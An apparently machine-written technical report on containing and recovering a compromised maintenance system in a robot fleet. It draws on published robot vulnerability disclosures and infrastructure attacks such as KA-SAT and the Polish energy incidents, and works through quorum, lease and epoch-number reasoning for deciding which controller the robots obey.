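# Cybersecurity of AI-controlled robot fleets: partitioning and recovering a compromised maintenance system while the rest operates

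## Robot fleets and the maintenance systems that serve them

A robot fleet is a group of mobile robots that share a workplace and receive commands from the same software. Warehouses, factories and hospitals use such fleets to move goods. The maintenance system consists of the servers, tools and accounts used to install software on the robots, change their settings, diagnose their faults and issue the cryptographic keys that robots and servers use to verify each other's identity. An intruder who takes over the maintenance system can use these functions to attack the whole fleet. The operator then has to regain control of heavy machines that move among people, but cannot trust the system normally used to repair them.

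One response to a compromised maintenance system is to divide the fleet, keep part of it working under restrictions, and use separate, trusted machines to clean the rest. Parts of this response already exist in distributed computing, control engineering, vehicle software and industrial security. No known published trial has combined them on a working fleet.

### The parts of a fleet

Each robot has sensors, motors and other actuators, a radio, and an onboard controller, the computer that turns sensor readings and orders into movement. In *RoboRebound*, a defence for groups of robots, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) do not count this computer among the parts that stay trustworthy after an attack, because operators must be able to reprogram it for different missions.

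The fleet controller is the software that assigns tasks and routes to the robots, and it is often partly a learned model. The German car industry's association, the VDA, publishes a common interface between fleet controllers and robots of different makes, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). Under this interface, the fleet controller hands out orders, directs traffic, resolves deadlocks, schedules charging and handles doors and lifts. The robot works out its own position, drives the route, carries out actions such as picking up a load, and reports its status continuously. Messages travel by radio through a broker, a server that passes each message to the machines subscribed to its topic. A robot that loses its connection to the broker keeps its order and drives on to the last point on the route that the fleet controller has released, so disconnecting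 the network does not stop a fleet at once.

The network also extends outside the building. *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025) draws on interviews and focus groups with more than 40 specialists and on visits to five warehouses. It describes a forward channel, through which the supplier maintains and updates the robots, and a backward channel, through which the robots send performance data. A former engineer at a robot supplier told the researchers that suppliers usually protect the forward channel well, but still considered this maintenance link the most likely route for the worst case, in which an attacker breaks into the supplier and uses the channel to reach its customers' warehouses. This is one engineer's judgement, not a measure of how often such attacks happen.

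### The path of a software update

Uptane, an open standard for updating car software, specifies which key signs what. A robot fleet can use the same signing arrangement if the robot's maker or operator takes the carmaker's role.

Suppose a supplier's developers finish a new build of an onboard controller. The supplier signs a description of the file with a private key that it keeps offline. The description includes the file's size and hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The carmaker confirms the fingerprint through a separate channel, such as a signed email between the two companies' staff, and tests the software. An administrator then logs in, preferably with a second proof of identity besides a password, and places the file in the image repository, the store of approved software.

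Other offline keys are used to sign the store's catalogue and the record of which supplier may sign for which parts. Uptane adds a snapshot key, for signing the list of files released together, and a timestamp key, for signing a notice of whether anything new has appeared. These two keys can stay online because the repository must renew their signatures often.

A second server, the director, selects which file each vehicle receives. The vehicle sends it a list of installed software, signed with the vehicle's device keys. The director checks the signatures, determines what the vehicle needs and signs new instructions with its online keys. The vehicle then downloads the file. A computer that performs full verification checks both the director's instructions and the catalogue before installing anything, then reports its new version in a message signed with its device key. Each repository also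 has a root key, which is used only to appoint and revoke the other keys. If there are eight administrators, Uptane recommends requiring at least five to sign before a root-level change takes effect.

The keys differ greatly in what they are worth to a thief:

| Credential | Usual place | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signing key | Offline, at the supplier | Sign false software for that supplier's parts; delivering it also takes control of the repositories |
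| Image repository's catalogue and root keys | Offline, held by administrators | Make altered software look approved, possibly for every vehicle |
| Director's signing keys | Online, on the server | Send harmful combinations of genuine files; install malicious software on simpler computers that skip the catalogue check |
| Device key | Inside the vehicle | Send false reports of what the vehicle is running |

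The protection here depends entirely on keeping the keys apart. If a fleet operator puts the signing key, the delivery instructions and the robots' administrator passwords on one maintenance server, an intruder can take over the entire chain with a single break-in.

### Why one server can put every robot in doubt

An attacker who takes over the fleet controller can send a robot to the wrong place, block an aisle with it or leave it idle. One who takes over the maintenance system can replace the program that interprets the robot's orders, including any check that would have refused a dangerous order. Maintenance systems usually need this access to every robot in service, because technicians cannot repair a robot's faulty controller without permission to overwrite it.

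The equivalent in office computing is endpoint management, the software a company uses to manage its staff's computers. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* attributes the danger to central control over devices, users and configurations, which lets an intruder act quickly and on a large scale. The notice is based on a warning from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, after the March 2026 attack on the medical-technology company Stryker, in which the attacker wiped data from thousands of devices, as Healthcare Dive reported. Central control can also spread mistakes. Rodríguez García and colleagues cite Tesla's 2021 recall of more than 11,000 cars, after a faulty remote update made cars brake suddenly while moving, and they see the same exposure in warehouses that update their robots remotely.

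The two systems overlap more in practice than in theory. VDA's interface lets the fleet controller order a robot to download a map, or to fetch and activate new security certificates with the matching private key. VDA warns that the robot cannot verify who sent such an order. It requires an encrypted connection for the download and advises checking new certificates before the robot activates them, but it leaves the security of the message channel to whoever configures the broker. An intruder who can send messages through the broker may therefore gain a power meant for the maintenance system.

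In this report, a robot is compromised if it runs software or obeys commands that an intruder controls, and suspect if it may be compromised and nobody has yet verified it. When an intruder takes over the maintenance system, every robot the system could have altered immediately becomes suspect, even if the intruder has touched none of them. Operators cannot rely on the server's log to rule out compromise, because the intruder may have edited it. The robots' own reports are also weak evidence because, according to Uptane, attackers who hold a device's keys can use them to send fraudulent version reports.

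After an intrusion into the maintenance system, the faults an operator must look for in the robots depend on how the robots verify new software. If every robot checks it against a catalogue signed with keys kept offline, an intruder who controls only the director can send old or mismatched versions but cannot install their own program. The operator still has to inspect the robots, but for fewer faults. If the robots accept whatever the maintenance server sends, the operator cannot rule out any kind of tampering.

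A compromised maintenance system that reaches the whole fleet may also leave no trustworthy robots to check the others. Defences for robot groups commonly assume that some will remain. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, design for an attacker who captures up to a fixed number of robots, perhaps during brief physical access to the place where they stand, so that the remaining robots can check the captured ones.

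### Stopping or continuing

Stopping every robot as a precaution ends the service, and a badly managed stop can hurt people. A robot may halt with a raised load or in front of an emergency exit, and a hospital may be waiting for what it carries. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats stopping as a procedure to test in advance. The paper proposes that when a faulty release reaches a fleet, the operator take the affected robots off the schedule. Each robot would then keep hold of its load and move to a stopping condition that the operator has already validated.

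Under VDA's interface, a robot carries out a shutdown order only when it is idle. Every robot must accept an order to pause, but in some configurations an order to resume can restart a robot that a worker paused with a button on the machine. An intruder who controls the command channel could therefore restart a robot while staff are relying on that button to keep it still.

Letting suspect robots run also carries risks. Gandhi and colleagues note that warehouse robots of the kind used by the British online grocer Ocado can travel at 8 metres per second, and that a compromised one could knock over shelves or ram its neighbours. It can also do harm just by sending false radio messages. In the team's simulation, 125 robots had to move as a group past obstacles to a destination. Ten compromised robots posed as others and reported false positions between the healthy robots and the goal. The healthy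 robots stayed away from those positions to avoid collisions that would never have happened, and the disturbance spread to robots that had no contact with the ten. The simulation used a flocking rule, which differs from warehouse routing, but Gandhi and colleagues found some variant of the weakness in all 34 published coordination methods they surveyed.

Two fires at Ocado warehouses give a rough idea of what a company can lose by keeping its robots running or by stopping them, though neither fire involved an intruder. As Rodríguez García and colleagues recount, a defective charging unit set a robot alight in 2019, and the other robots kept working while the fire spread. It burned for four days, and rebuilding took two years and cost £100 million. Fire detection had also failed, so continued operation explains only part of the loss. The insurer, FM Global, later listed an inadequate procedure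 for shutting down the automation among the risks at such sites. A later fire, which began when three robots collided, damaged only one part of the storage grid, but the automation was stopped for several days. Ocado cancelled about 300,000 orders and lost an estimated £35 million in sales.

Running only part of the fleet is a middle course between these outcomes, but not every building permits it. A retail executive told Rodríguez García and colleagues that most high-density storage systems have to stop completely when something fails. Robots that roam an open floor are easier to separate than robots that share one metal grid.

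### An invented warehouse and its four tasks

In a hypothetical warehouse, 60 robots work on an open floor. Five computers each run a copy, or replica, of the fleet controller. One maintenance server installs software on both the robots and the replicas. A technician finds an unknown administrator account on that server, and the server's log shows a single update sent to eight robots. All 60 robots and all five replicas are suspect.

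To contain the intrusion, the staff must first cut the server's links to the robots and revoke its keys. Then they partition the fleet, which means deliberately dividing it into groups with separate commands, networks and, where needed, floor space. Floor space matters because a robot with no radio contact can still drive into another. The staff quarantine the eight robots in the log by blocking their communication, and if necessary their movement, until someone has verified them.

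Meanwhile, the warehouse has to keep working. Robots that cannot work under acceptable restrictions go into a safe state where they can do little harm, such as standing still, lowering the load or moving slowly under a simple controller. The others need exactly one source of commands. If the old fleet controller and its replacement both command the same robots, a situation engineers call split brain, two robots may receive right of way through the same aisle.

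Designers can prevent this in several ways. A quorum is the number of replicas that must agree before a command is valid. With a quorum of three out of five, two rival commands can both pass only if at least one replica backs both, which a working replica will not do. A replica with a Byzantine fault might do so, because such a fault can involve any kind of misbehaviour, including sending false messages or different messages to different recipients. Tolerating these faults requires larger quorums. A lease is authority to command that expires unless the holder renews it, so a controller cut off from the robots loses its power over them without anyone having to reach it. An epoch number is a counter that increases whenever the controller changes, and robots reject any command that carries an old number. These measures work only if the intruder has not altered most of the replicas or the robots'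 own checks, and in the invented warehouse one server could have altered them all.

The third task is therefore to build a clean zone from verified parts. This is a separate set of machines, accounts, keys and network links from which the staff run the recovery. Verification begins with a root of trust, a small component, usually hardware or read-only code, that must be correct for all later checks to be reliable.

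The staff restore and verify the fleet from the clean zone. They choose a restore point, the dated backup they will use to rebuild a system. A recent backup may already contain the intruder's changes, while an old one brings back faults that later updates had fixed. They can check the result with remote attestation, a protocol by which a device proves to another machine what software it holds. For cars, Uptane recommends the stricter measure of updating affected vehicles by hand after important signing keys are stolen, because without trusted hardware it is difficult to be sure that a remote repair has reached a compromised computer securely.

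Artificial intelligence makes both checking and restoring harder. A learned controller can be difficult to replay exactly, which weakens any check that re-runs a robot's recorded inputs and compares the outcome with what the robot did. Staff must also recover the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its maps and its stored memory, all of which must match the controller code, the firmware and each robot's calibration. *Physical AI* stresses this requirement for weights.

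If a technician in the invented warehouse needs half an hour to restore and check one robot by hand, all 60 robots will take 30 hours of labour. During much of this work, verified and suspect robots will be in the same building, and staff will have to decide which may move.

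## Security tests and incidents in deployed fleets

In the invented warehouse, one maintenance server can reach all 60 robots. Security researchers have found similar arrangements in several robots on sale, most of them for homes and gardens. Attackers have used management systems to disable satellite modems, equipment at power sites and office computers. The researchers' tests give an idea of how many machines one intruder could reach, and the attacks provide evidence about what keeps working afterwards and how long repairs take.

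### Tests on robots already on sale

Yarbo makes robots that mow lawns and clear snow. Its mower weighs over 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) and connects to the internet through Wi-Fi and the mobile network. In May 2026 Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, reported that he could take control of Yarbo robots around the world. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, every unit had the same root password, which gives full control of the robot's operating system. Owners could not change it permanently, because each update restored the original. Makris could also obtain owners' locations, email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and video.

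He demonstrated his control by having his own mower run him over. An attacker could re-arm a mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). The resume order in VDA's interface can create a similar hazard in warehouses. TechSpot reported that 11,000 Yarbo robots were within an attacker's reach, while the radio station WFMD reported roughly 6,000.

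When Makris first contacted Yarbo, the company defended the access as a deliberate feature that let its staff fix customers' mechanical and software problems. He then went to a reporter at The Verge, who confirmed the findings by visiting owners whom Makris had located through their robots. One of them, a retired network architect, had put his mower on a separate guest network with its own filters. This may protect an owner's other devices from the mower, but it left the mower's link to its manufacturer open.

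Yarbo changed its position on 8 May, when its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann accepted the core findings and admitted that the first response had not reflected their seriousness. By then the company had reset the root passwords and temporarily disabled the remote diagnostic connections. Yarbo later announced that it had retired the fleet-wide root passwords and revoked the shared credentials for remote support. According to its most recent update, with firmware version 3.13.11 each robot uses its own certificate to obtain short-lived credentials for connecting to Yarbo's servers, and users can send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use. These are the company's own claims, and no one appears to have confirmed them independently.

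Yarbo's robots had a monitoring function that restored certain deleted files and services. The company had built it to protect important files from accidental loss, but it could also make remote-access software hard for an owner to remove. A similar function in a warehouse robot could restore files or services that staff had deleted to contain an intrusion.

Yarbo also delivered its fixes over the internet, and asked owners who had taken their robots offline to reconnect them briefly. This is reasonable when a researcher has reported a flaw and the manufacturer still controls its own servers. If an intruder controlled those servers, reconnecting the isolated robots would return them to the intruder's control.

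Hookii's Neomow, another robotic lawnmower, had a similar weakness. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested it with CAI, an AI agent that started with only the product's name and worked under human supervision. They found that every Hookii mower carried the same login details for the company's message server. Through that server they counted 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. They also found at least one external client, possibly an intruder, a contractor or another researcher, that had downloaded about 725 megabytes from the server over 49 days. It is unclear what, if anything, Hookii has repaired.

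The team found 38 flaws in three products, including the mower. The other two, a window-cleaning robot from HOBOT and a powered exoskeleton from Hypershell, accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone in range, which for the window cleaner was up to about 70 metres. An attacker using Bluetooth has to get close to each machine in turn, whereas Hookii's shared login gave access to all the connected mowers at once.

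Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI, and they rated the severity of the flaws themselves. They argue that finding such flaws previously took months of specialised research. Yet a separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their own times under controlled conditions. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that these products are insecure than that AI has made finding their flaws much faster.

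In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an independent engineer, was using AI to build an app to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He accidentally gained access to 6,700 vacuums around the world, including their floor plans, live video and remote controls, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. The cause was poor access control on DJI's servers. DJI had already been working on a fix and released updates, but some problems remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN.

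In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot, each of which could give an attacker full control of the computer that handles the robot's movement. One attack could begin over Bluetooth and relied on a Unitree cloud service that released a robot's key material without checking whether the customer requesting it owned that robot. Unitree corrected the ownership check in July, which blocks the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not verify which firmware version, if any, fixes the flaws in the robot itself. Laflamme also tested whether an attack could spread between robots, but with only two robots in one room.

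### One secret or one service for every robot

Yarbo and Hookii had put the same secret in every machine. At DJI and Unitree, a central service did not properly check which customer was entitled to which robot. Yarbo had this problem too. NVD, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, records that any valid login to Yarbo's cloud, even an ordinary customer's, could be used to reach robots anywhere in the world. Removing the shared password from the app would not have solved this, because one stolen login could still give access to the whole fleet unless the cloud limited each login to particular robots. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) warned that an attacker might be able to send operational commands to the fleet.

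A shared password lets maintenance technicians log in to any robot without looking up its details, but anyone who takes one robot apart may learn how to log in to all the others. Giving each robot its own password removes this danger.

Individual passwords do not protect the robots from an intruder who takes over the server that manages them. In May, Yarbo was testing a credential service that would derive each robot's password from its identity. If such a service uses one master secret, an intruder who obtains that secret can work out every password. Yarbo's announcement does not give enough detail to tell whether its service uses a master secret.

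Suppose the invented warehouse gives each of its 60 robots a different password but keeps all the passwords on the maintenance server. An intruder who steals one password can reach only one robot, but one who takes over the server can reach all 60. The operator could instead use two maintenance servers for 30 robots each, with different administrators, passwords and signing keys. After a break-in at one server, the operator would then have to distrust only half the fleet, provided that no supplier account or remote-access device served both halves. Staff would have to duplicate work for every update.

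Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose instead that AI agents repair robots automatically by changing passwords and switching off exposed maintenance functions. Such an agent would need much the same powers over the robots as the existing maintenance system, so an intruder could also use it to reach the fleet, unless the operator limited it to a few robots at a time.

### Limits of the tests

All these researchers measured how many robots they could contact or command. They did not try to isolate part of a fleet, keep the other robots working or restore the affected ones, which would have been hard to do with robots that belonged to other people. The manufacturers' repairs also provide little evidence about recovery from an attack, because the manufacturers were fixing vulnerabilities that researchers had reported and did not have to remove an intruder who was resisting them.

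These cases also do not show how common such flaws are, because researchers usually publish when they have found something, and robots that withstand a test seldom make the news. Several of the findings also come from the same few people. Laflamme is one of Mayoral-Vilches's co-authors on the Hookii study. Makris had earlier investigated an undisclosed remote-access service in a Unitree product with another researcher. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), he said he could not determine whether Unitree had intended a surveillance backdoor or had designed the product carelessly.

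All the robots except the G1 EDU were consumer products. Industrial fleets may be better protected, since their buyers can demand security in contracts and employ staff to monitor the network. But they may also have older software and more suppliers with remote access. The tests don't show which is more common.

### The attack on the KA-SAT satellite network

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems on the network of KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband internet in Europe. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, traced the intrusion to a misconfigured remote-access device. The attacker had used it to enter the trusted network from which staff managed the service. From there, the attacker sent genuine management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote essential data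 in the modems' memory, leaving them unable to connect.

The staff were dealing with another attack at that moment. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine had begun to flood the network with malicious traffic. Employees of Viasat and of Skylogic, which operated this part of the network, forced these modems offline, but others took their place over the next several hours. Around the same time, the number of connected modems began to fall slowly. At about 04:15 the losses accelerated, and within roughly 45 minutes modems across much of Europe had gone offline. Viasat does not describe the flood of traffic as a diversion from this more damaging attack.

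Signed software updates would probably not have prevented the damage. Viasat found no tampering with the modems' software and no evidence that the attacker had used the normal update process. The attacker used commands that the modems were designed to carry out. Robots also accept powerful commands that install no software, such as orders to change settings or download a map. If an operator checks signatures only on software, an intruder in the maintenance system could still send these commands.

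The attack stayed within the network partition that served home broadband customers. Government and mobile users on the same satellite kept their service. The partitions also had different operators. Viasat managed the government and mobile users directly, while Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, ran the affected partition under a temporary agreement that followed Viasat's purchase of the business. Viasat's account does not identify what kept the attacker out of the other partitions, or establish that the attacker tried to enter them. No smaller division within the affected partition stopped the commands, which reached Ukraine and other parts of Europe.

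Viasat and Skylogic largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days. Restoring customers' modems took longer, though Viasat repaired some over the air. A factory reset could fully restore a disabled modem, but Viasat sells through distributors and rarely deals directly with the people who have the modems at home. The company considered replacing the modem the most efficient solution for many customers, and had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to distributors by the time it published its account.

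The attack also cut the connection to about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. Their operators could no longer monitor them remotely, but the turbines kept running in automatic mode. On 19 April, 54 days after the attack, Enercon announced that more than 95% were back online.

The turbines lost a communications link, but the controllers that ran them remained intact. The case is good evidence that a machine with sound local control can keep working for weeks without its remote service, but it provides no evidence that a machine can safely continue after an intruder has altered its local controller. Every robot in the invented warehouse is suspect because an intruder may have done that.

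### Attacks on Polish power sites and on Stryker

On 29 December 2025, an attacker damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the attacker damaged the controllers that connect each farm's substation to the distribution grid operator. The farms lost contact with the operators but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska warned that the attacker had gained enough access to put generation at risk too. The farms' continued output so does not prove that their generating equipment was safely separated from the intrusion.

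The attacker did not need a central server that controlled all the farms. Many devices still had their factory passwords, and companies in this industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites. These habits can expose many sites to the same attack, even when they are far apart. At some farms, the computers that staff used to monitor the substation had a different administrator password. The attacker tried and failed to get into these computers, and they were not damaged. CERT Polska does not give the number of computers in each group, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the use of separate passwords.

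At most of the affected farms, the attacker put corrupted firmware on the substation controllers. Some of these devices could check the signature on new firmware, but their operators had not switched the function on. Even if they had, the attacker might have bypassed it, because those firmware versions had a flaw that the manufacturer fixed only in a later release. An operator who relies on signed updates to narrow the search after an intrusion therefore has to know whether each robot was checking signatures at the time and which firmware version it was running.

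The same attacker also tried to erase computers at a large heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The attacker sent out the destructive program through the tool that the plant's owner used to distribute settings to its Windows computers, but separate security software on the computers detected and blocked it. Investigators found suspicious activity in the plant's network dating back to March, nine months earlier, but could not confirm that the same intruder was responsible for all of it. If the attack had succeeded, staff might have needed backups from before that March to restore clean systems.

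In August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed another attack from the same day, on a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attacker's route from one of the wind farms to the plant through a private mobile network. A grid company ran this network to communicate with equipment at different sites. Outsiders could not join it directly, but a misconfiguration let any device on it connect to any other. Robots on a private radio network could be exposed in the same way if the operator has not blocked connections between them.

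At the plant, the attacker stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and the water treatment system, and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them. At about 7:30 a.m., roughly half an hour after the shutdown, staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. The interruption was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

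This quick recovery carried considerable risk because the attacker remained in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after staff began restoring equipment, and could have attacked the restored controllers again. The staff did not know they were under attack, and the plant at first blamed the shutdown on contractors' engineers who were doing maintenance that day. The factory resets also erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that nobody could recover them. A fleet operator who restored robots immediately would lose evidence in the same way, unless staff first copied the records or set aside some affected robots for investigation.

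The March 2026 attack on Stryker affected office computers, but it is relevant because the attacker misused a central management tool, which Cybersecurity Dive identified as Microsoft Intune. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) put the number of wiped devices in the tens of thousands, while other press reports mention thousands. Stryker does not appear to have confirmed either figure. CISA advised companies to require a second administrator's approval for device wipes.

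Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) record disruption to ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals postponed some operations because implants made for individual patients were delivered late. Stryker's products in hospitals kept working. The company said some had no network connection and others ran on systems separate from its corporate network. It also said the remote systems used to maintain one group of hospital communication products were isolated from the affected network. That separation is particularly relevant to robot fleets because a product that runs independently in daily use can still be exposed through its maintenance connection.

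Stryker first reported no sign of malware, but on 23 March, twelve days after the attack, it announced that investigators had found a malicious file the attacker had used to run commands and hide activity. Stryker added that the file could not spread and that investigators had found no malicious activity directed at customers. An operator who decides which robots are safe in the first hours of an intrusion may likewise have to reverse that decision.

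### What kept running and how long recovery took

The table compares the incidents in which an attacker caused an interruption.

| Incident | What stopped | What kept running | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA-SAT modems, February 2022 | Home broadband for tens of thousands of customers | Service for government and mobile users | Network stable within days; modem replacement took longer |
| Enercon turbines, February 2022 | Remote monitoring of about 5,800 turbines | Electricity generation in automatic mode | More than 95% back online after 54 days |
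| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Contact with grid companies at 30 or more farms | Electricity generation | Duration unclear |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A steam turbine and water treatment | Heat and electricity supply to customers | Short interruption |
| Stryker, March 2026 | Ordering, manufacturing and shipping | Medical products in hospitals | Still under way after 12 days; later complete |

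Recovery was fastest at the smaller Polish plant, where staff had backups of the control programs and could work directly on a limited number of controllers. KA-SAT's engineers could repair the central network within days, but the disabled modems were in homes across Europe. Stryker had to restore factories and ordering systems around the world before it reported, in a filing described by MedTech Dive, that it was fully operational.

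Like the Polish plant, a warehouse keeps its machines in one building where technicians can reach them, but it has more of them to restore, and its robots share floor space. The plant's staff also restored their controllers without first removing the attacker, so their recovery time is not a fair estimate for an operator who builds a clean zone first.

Some machines kept working, for different reasons. Enercon's turbines had their own controllers, and the attack reached only the communications service. Stryker's products did not depend on the corporate network. The unaffected KA-SAT customers were on partitions with different management. The Polish farms could generate power without a working connection to the grid company, but the attacker may also have lacked the time, knowledge or intention to stop generation.

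The attackers' aims also limit how far these incidents apply to robot fleets. CERT Polska described the December attacks in its first report as purely destructive, and Viasat believed that the attacker on KA-SAT wanted to interrupt service. A modem that can no longer connect is easy to identify as damaged. An intruder in a robot fleet might instead leave the machines working and make small changes to their routes, speeds or safety checks. Staff would have no obvious failures to point them to the compromised robots, and the attacker could be relying on those robots to keep operating.

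A wind turbine is fixed to its foundation and can run for weeks without coordinating its movements with its neighbours. A warehouse robot under VDA's interface cannot, even if its software is untouched, because it soon reaches the end of its released route. For the invented warehouse to keep moving goods, some controller has to keep releasing routes, and the robots need a reliable way to recognise that controller.

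## Theory: deciding which controller the robots obey

### Five replicas divided three and two

Suppose a network fault in the hypothetical warehouse separates replicas A and B of the fleet controller from C, D and E. Each side stops hearing from the other and can't tell whether the missing replicas have crashed or are still working. If both sides keep sending orders, the warehouse is under split control, and A may send robot 12 into aisle 4 while C sends robot 31 into the same aisle from the far end.

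A majority quorum prevents this. Suppose a controller needs the agreement of three of the five replicas. C, D and E can supply it, but A and B cannot. The rule works even when neither side can detect the other's state, because any two groups of three share at least one replica. If the network splits into groups of two, two and one, no group has a quorum, so no controller may command the robots.

Collecting three agreements for every order takes time, so designers often let the quorum appoint one replica to command alone for a while. If A held this appointment before the fault, it may keep sending orders after C, D and E have appointed C, because it has received no notice of the change. Epoch numbers protect the robots from these orders. If A's appointment is number 7, C's is number 8, and each order carries the number of its sender's appointment. Each robot stores the highest number it has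 received, in memory that survives a restart, and rejects any order with a lower one.

A robot that can receive messages only from A will never learn of epoch 8. A lease covers this case because A cannot reach a quorum to renew it, so C only has to wait for A's lease to expire.

The same problem occurs with shared files. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that obtains a lease on a file and then freezes for longer than the lease lasts. When it resumes, it writes to the file without noticing that the lease has expired. According to a note distributed with etcd, a program that servers use to share settings and locks, leases cannot by themselves guarantee that only one machine acts, because they depend on the clocks of both the machine that grants the lease and the one that holds it. The note recommends that the storage check a number attached to each request,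 as robots do when they check epoch numbers.

### One change of controller in seconds

Assume A's lease ends at 10 seconds and each machine's clock may be up to half a second fast or slow. Two clocks can then differ by a full second, so C waits until its own clock reads 11 seconds before taking over.

| True time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A quorum renews A's lease in epoch 7 |
| 4 s | The network fault cuts A and B off from C, D and E |
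| 9 s | A, still within its lease, orders robot 12 into aisle 4, but the network delays the message |
| 10.5 s | A's slow clock reads 10 s and A stops sending orders; C's fast clock reads 11 s and its wait ends |
| 11 s | C, D and E appoint C for epoch 8; robot 12 receives the new number and stores it |
| 12 s | C gives aisle 4 to robot 31 |
| 14 s | A's delayed order reaches robot 12, which rejects it because 7 is lower than 8 |

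If C had taken over when its fast clock read 10 seconds, it would have started at 9.5 seconds, one second before A stopped. The extra wait removes this overlap but leaves the robots without new orders for longer.

The lease could not stop the order that arrived at 14 seconds, because A had sent it before the lease ended. Long network delays do occur. Kleppmann cites an incident at the software company GitHub in which the network held packets for about 90 seconds. Robot 12 rejected the order only because it had already stored the number 8. If C's announcement had not reached it, the robot would have driven into aisle 4. To guard against this, each order can carry the lease's end time, so that a robot rejects any order that arrives after that time by the robot's own clock.

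Robots also need time to carry out an order. If A's message had arrived promptly, at 9 seconds, robot 12 would have been right to accept it. A 20-metre route at 1.5 metres per second takes about 13 seconds, so the robot would still have been in the aisle at 22 seconds, long after A's lease had ended. C would not have known about the order, because A could not report it to the other side.

The operator could forbid any order that a robot cannot complete before the lease ends. Under that rule, A could have released only about a metre and a half of floor at 9 seconds. Without the rule, C must treat every area that A might have released as occupied until the robots there have reported their positions or had time to finish their routes.

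### What robots cut off from the quorum can do

Suppose 24 of the 60 robots can receive orders only from controllers A and B. When the lease runs out, these robots can stop at once, finish the routes already released to them, or keep taking new orders from A and risk meeting robots that C has sent along the same routes. A cannot know what C has ordered while the network is broken, so better clocks would not remove the need to choose.

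Robots that stop at once may block aisles that the other 36 need. If they instead finish their released routes, as VDA's interface already provides for disconnected robots, they end at known points, but C has to keep those routes free. Longer released routes let a robot do more work after it loses contact, but the operator has to close more of the floor to the others.

Control systems spread over several sites handle lost contact in much the same way. In *GEOSHIELD*, a design for systems such as railways and power grids, Cai and Phan (2025) describe sites that switch to a safe mode when an expected message does not arrive in time. They note that an intruder can shut down healthy equipment by delaying messages, without sending any false commands. Their design counts each computer's late and missing messages and temporarily bars any computer that exceeds its limit from communicating with other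 sites. It does not specifically handle attacks on the network itself, such as flooding it with traffic. In a warehouse, an intruder could still stop the robots by blocking the radio channel, which would prevent lease renewals.

Cai and Phan use the 2011 rail crash at Wenzhou in China to show the danger of authorising movement on old information. Lightning had disabled a train's communication equipment, and its driver was moving it slowly by hand. The control centre did not receive the train's current status, and a faulty control unit let a second train onto the occupied track. The collision killed 40 people. A fleet controller that loses contact with a robot should therefore assume that the robot is still on the floor and may be moving.

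### When a replica lies

A majority quorum copes with replicas that crash or lose contact. Liskov's *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes how she and her colleagues addressed this problem in the 1980s and later moved on to replicas that misbehave in arbitrary ways. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented an algorithm for such Byzantine faults that was fast enough for practical use.

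Three replicas are too few to tolerate one compromised replica. Suppose A and B work correctly, L is compromised, and any two replicas form a quorum. L sends A a vote for giving aisle 4 to robot 12, and sends B a vote for giving it to robot 31. A and L then form a quorum for robot 12, B and L form one for robot 31, and both orders pass.

To find the number needed, let *n* be the number of replicas, *f* the number that may be faulty, and *q* the quorum. The faulty replicas may never answer, so the others must be able to reach a decision without them:

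*q* ≤ *n* − *f*

Any two quorums must also share at least one honest replica, which will refuse to back two conflicting orders. Two quorums overlap in at least 2*q* − *n* replicas. Up to *f* of these may be liars, so the overlap must be larger than *f*:

2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1

Using the largest quorum allowed, *n* − *f*, gives 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* ≥ *f* + 1, which simplifies to *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Tolerating one compromised replica therefore takes four replicas and a quorum of three. Any two quorums then share at least two replicas, at least one of which is not compromised.

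A quorum of three of the warehouse's five replicas is no longer enough, because two groups of three may share only one replica, and that one may be the one sending false messages. The operator has to raise the quorum to four. If the network then splits the replicas three and two, neither side has a quorum and the whole fleet must stop issuing new orders, whereas with a quorum of three the larger side could have continued.

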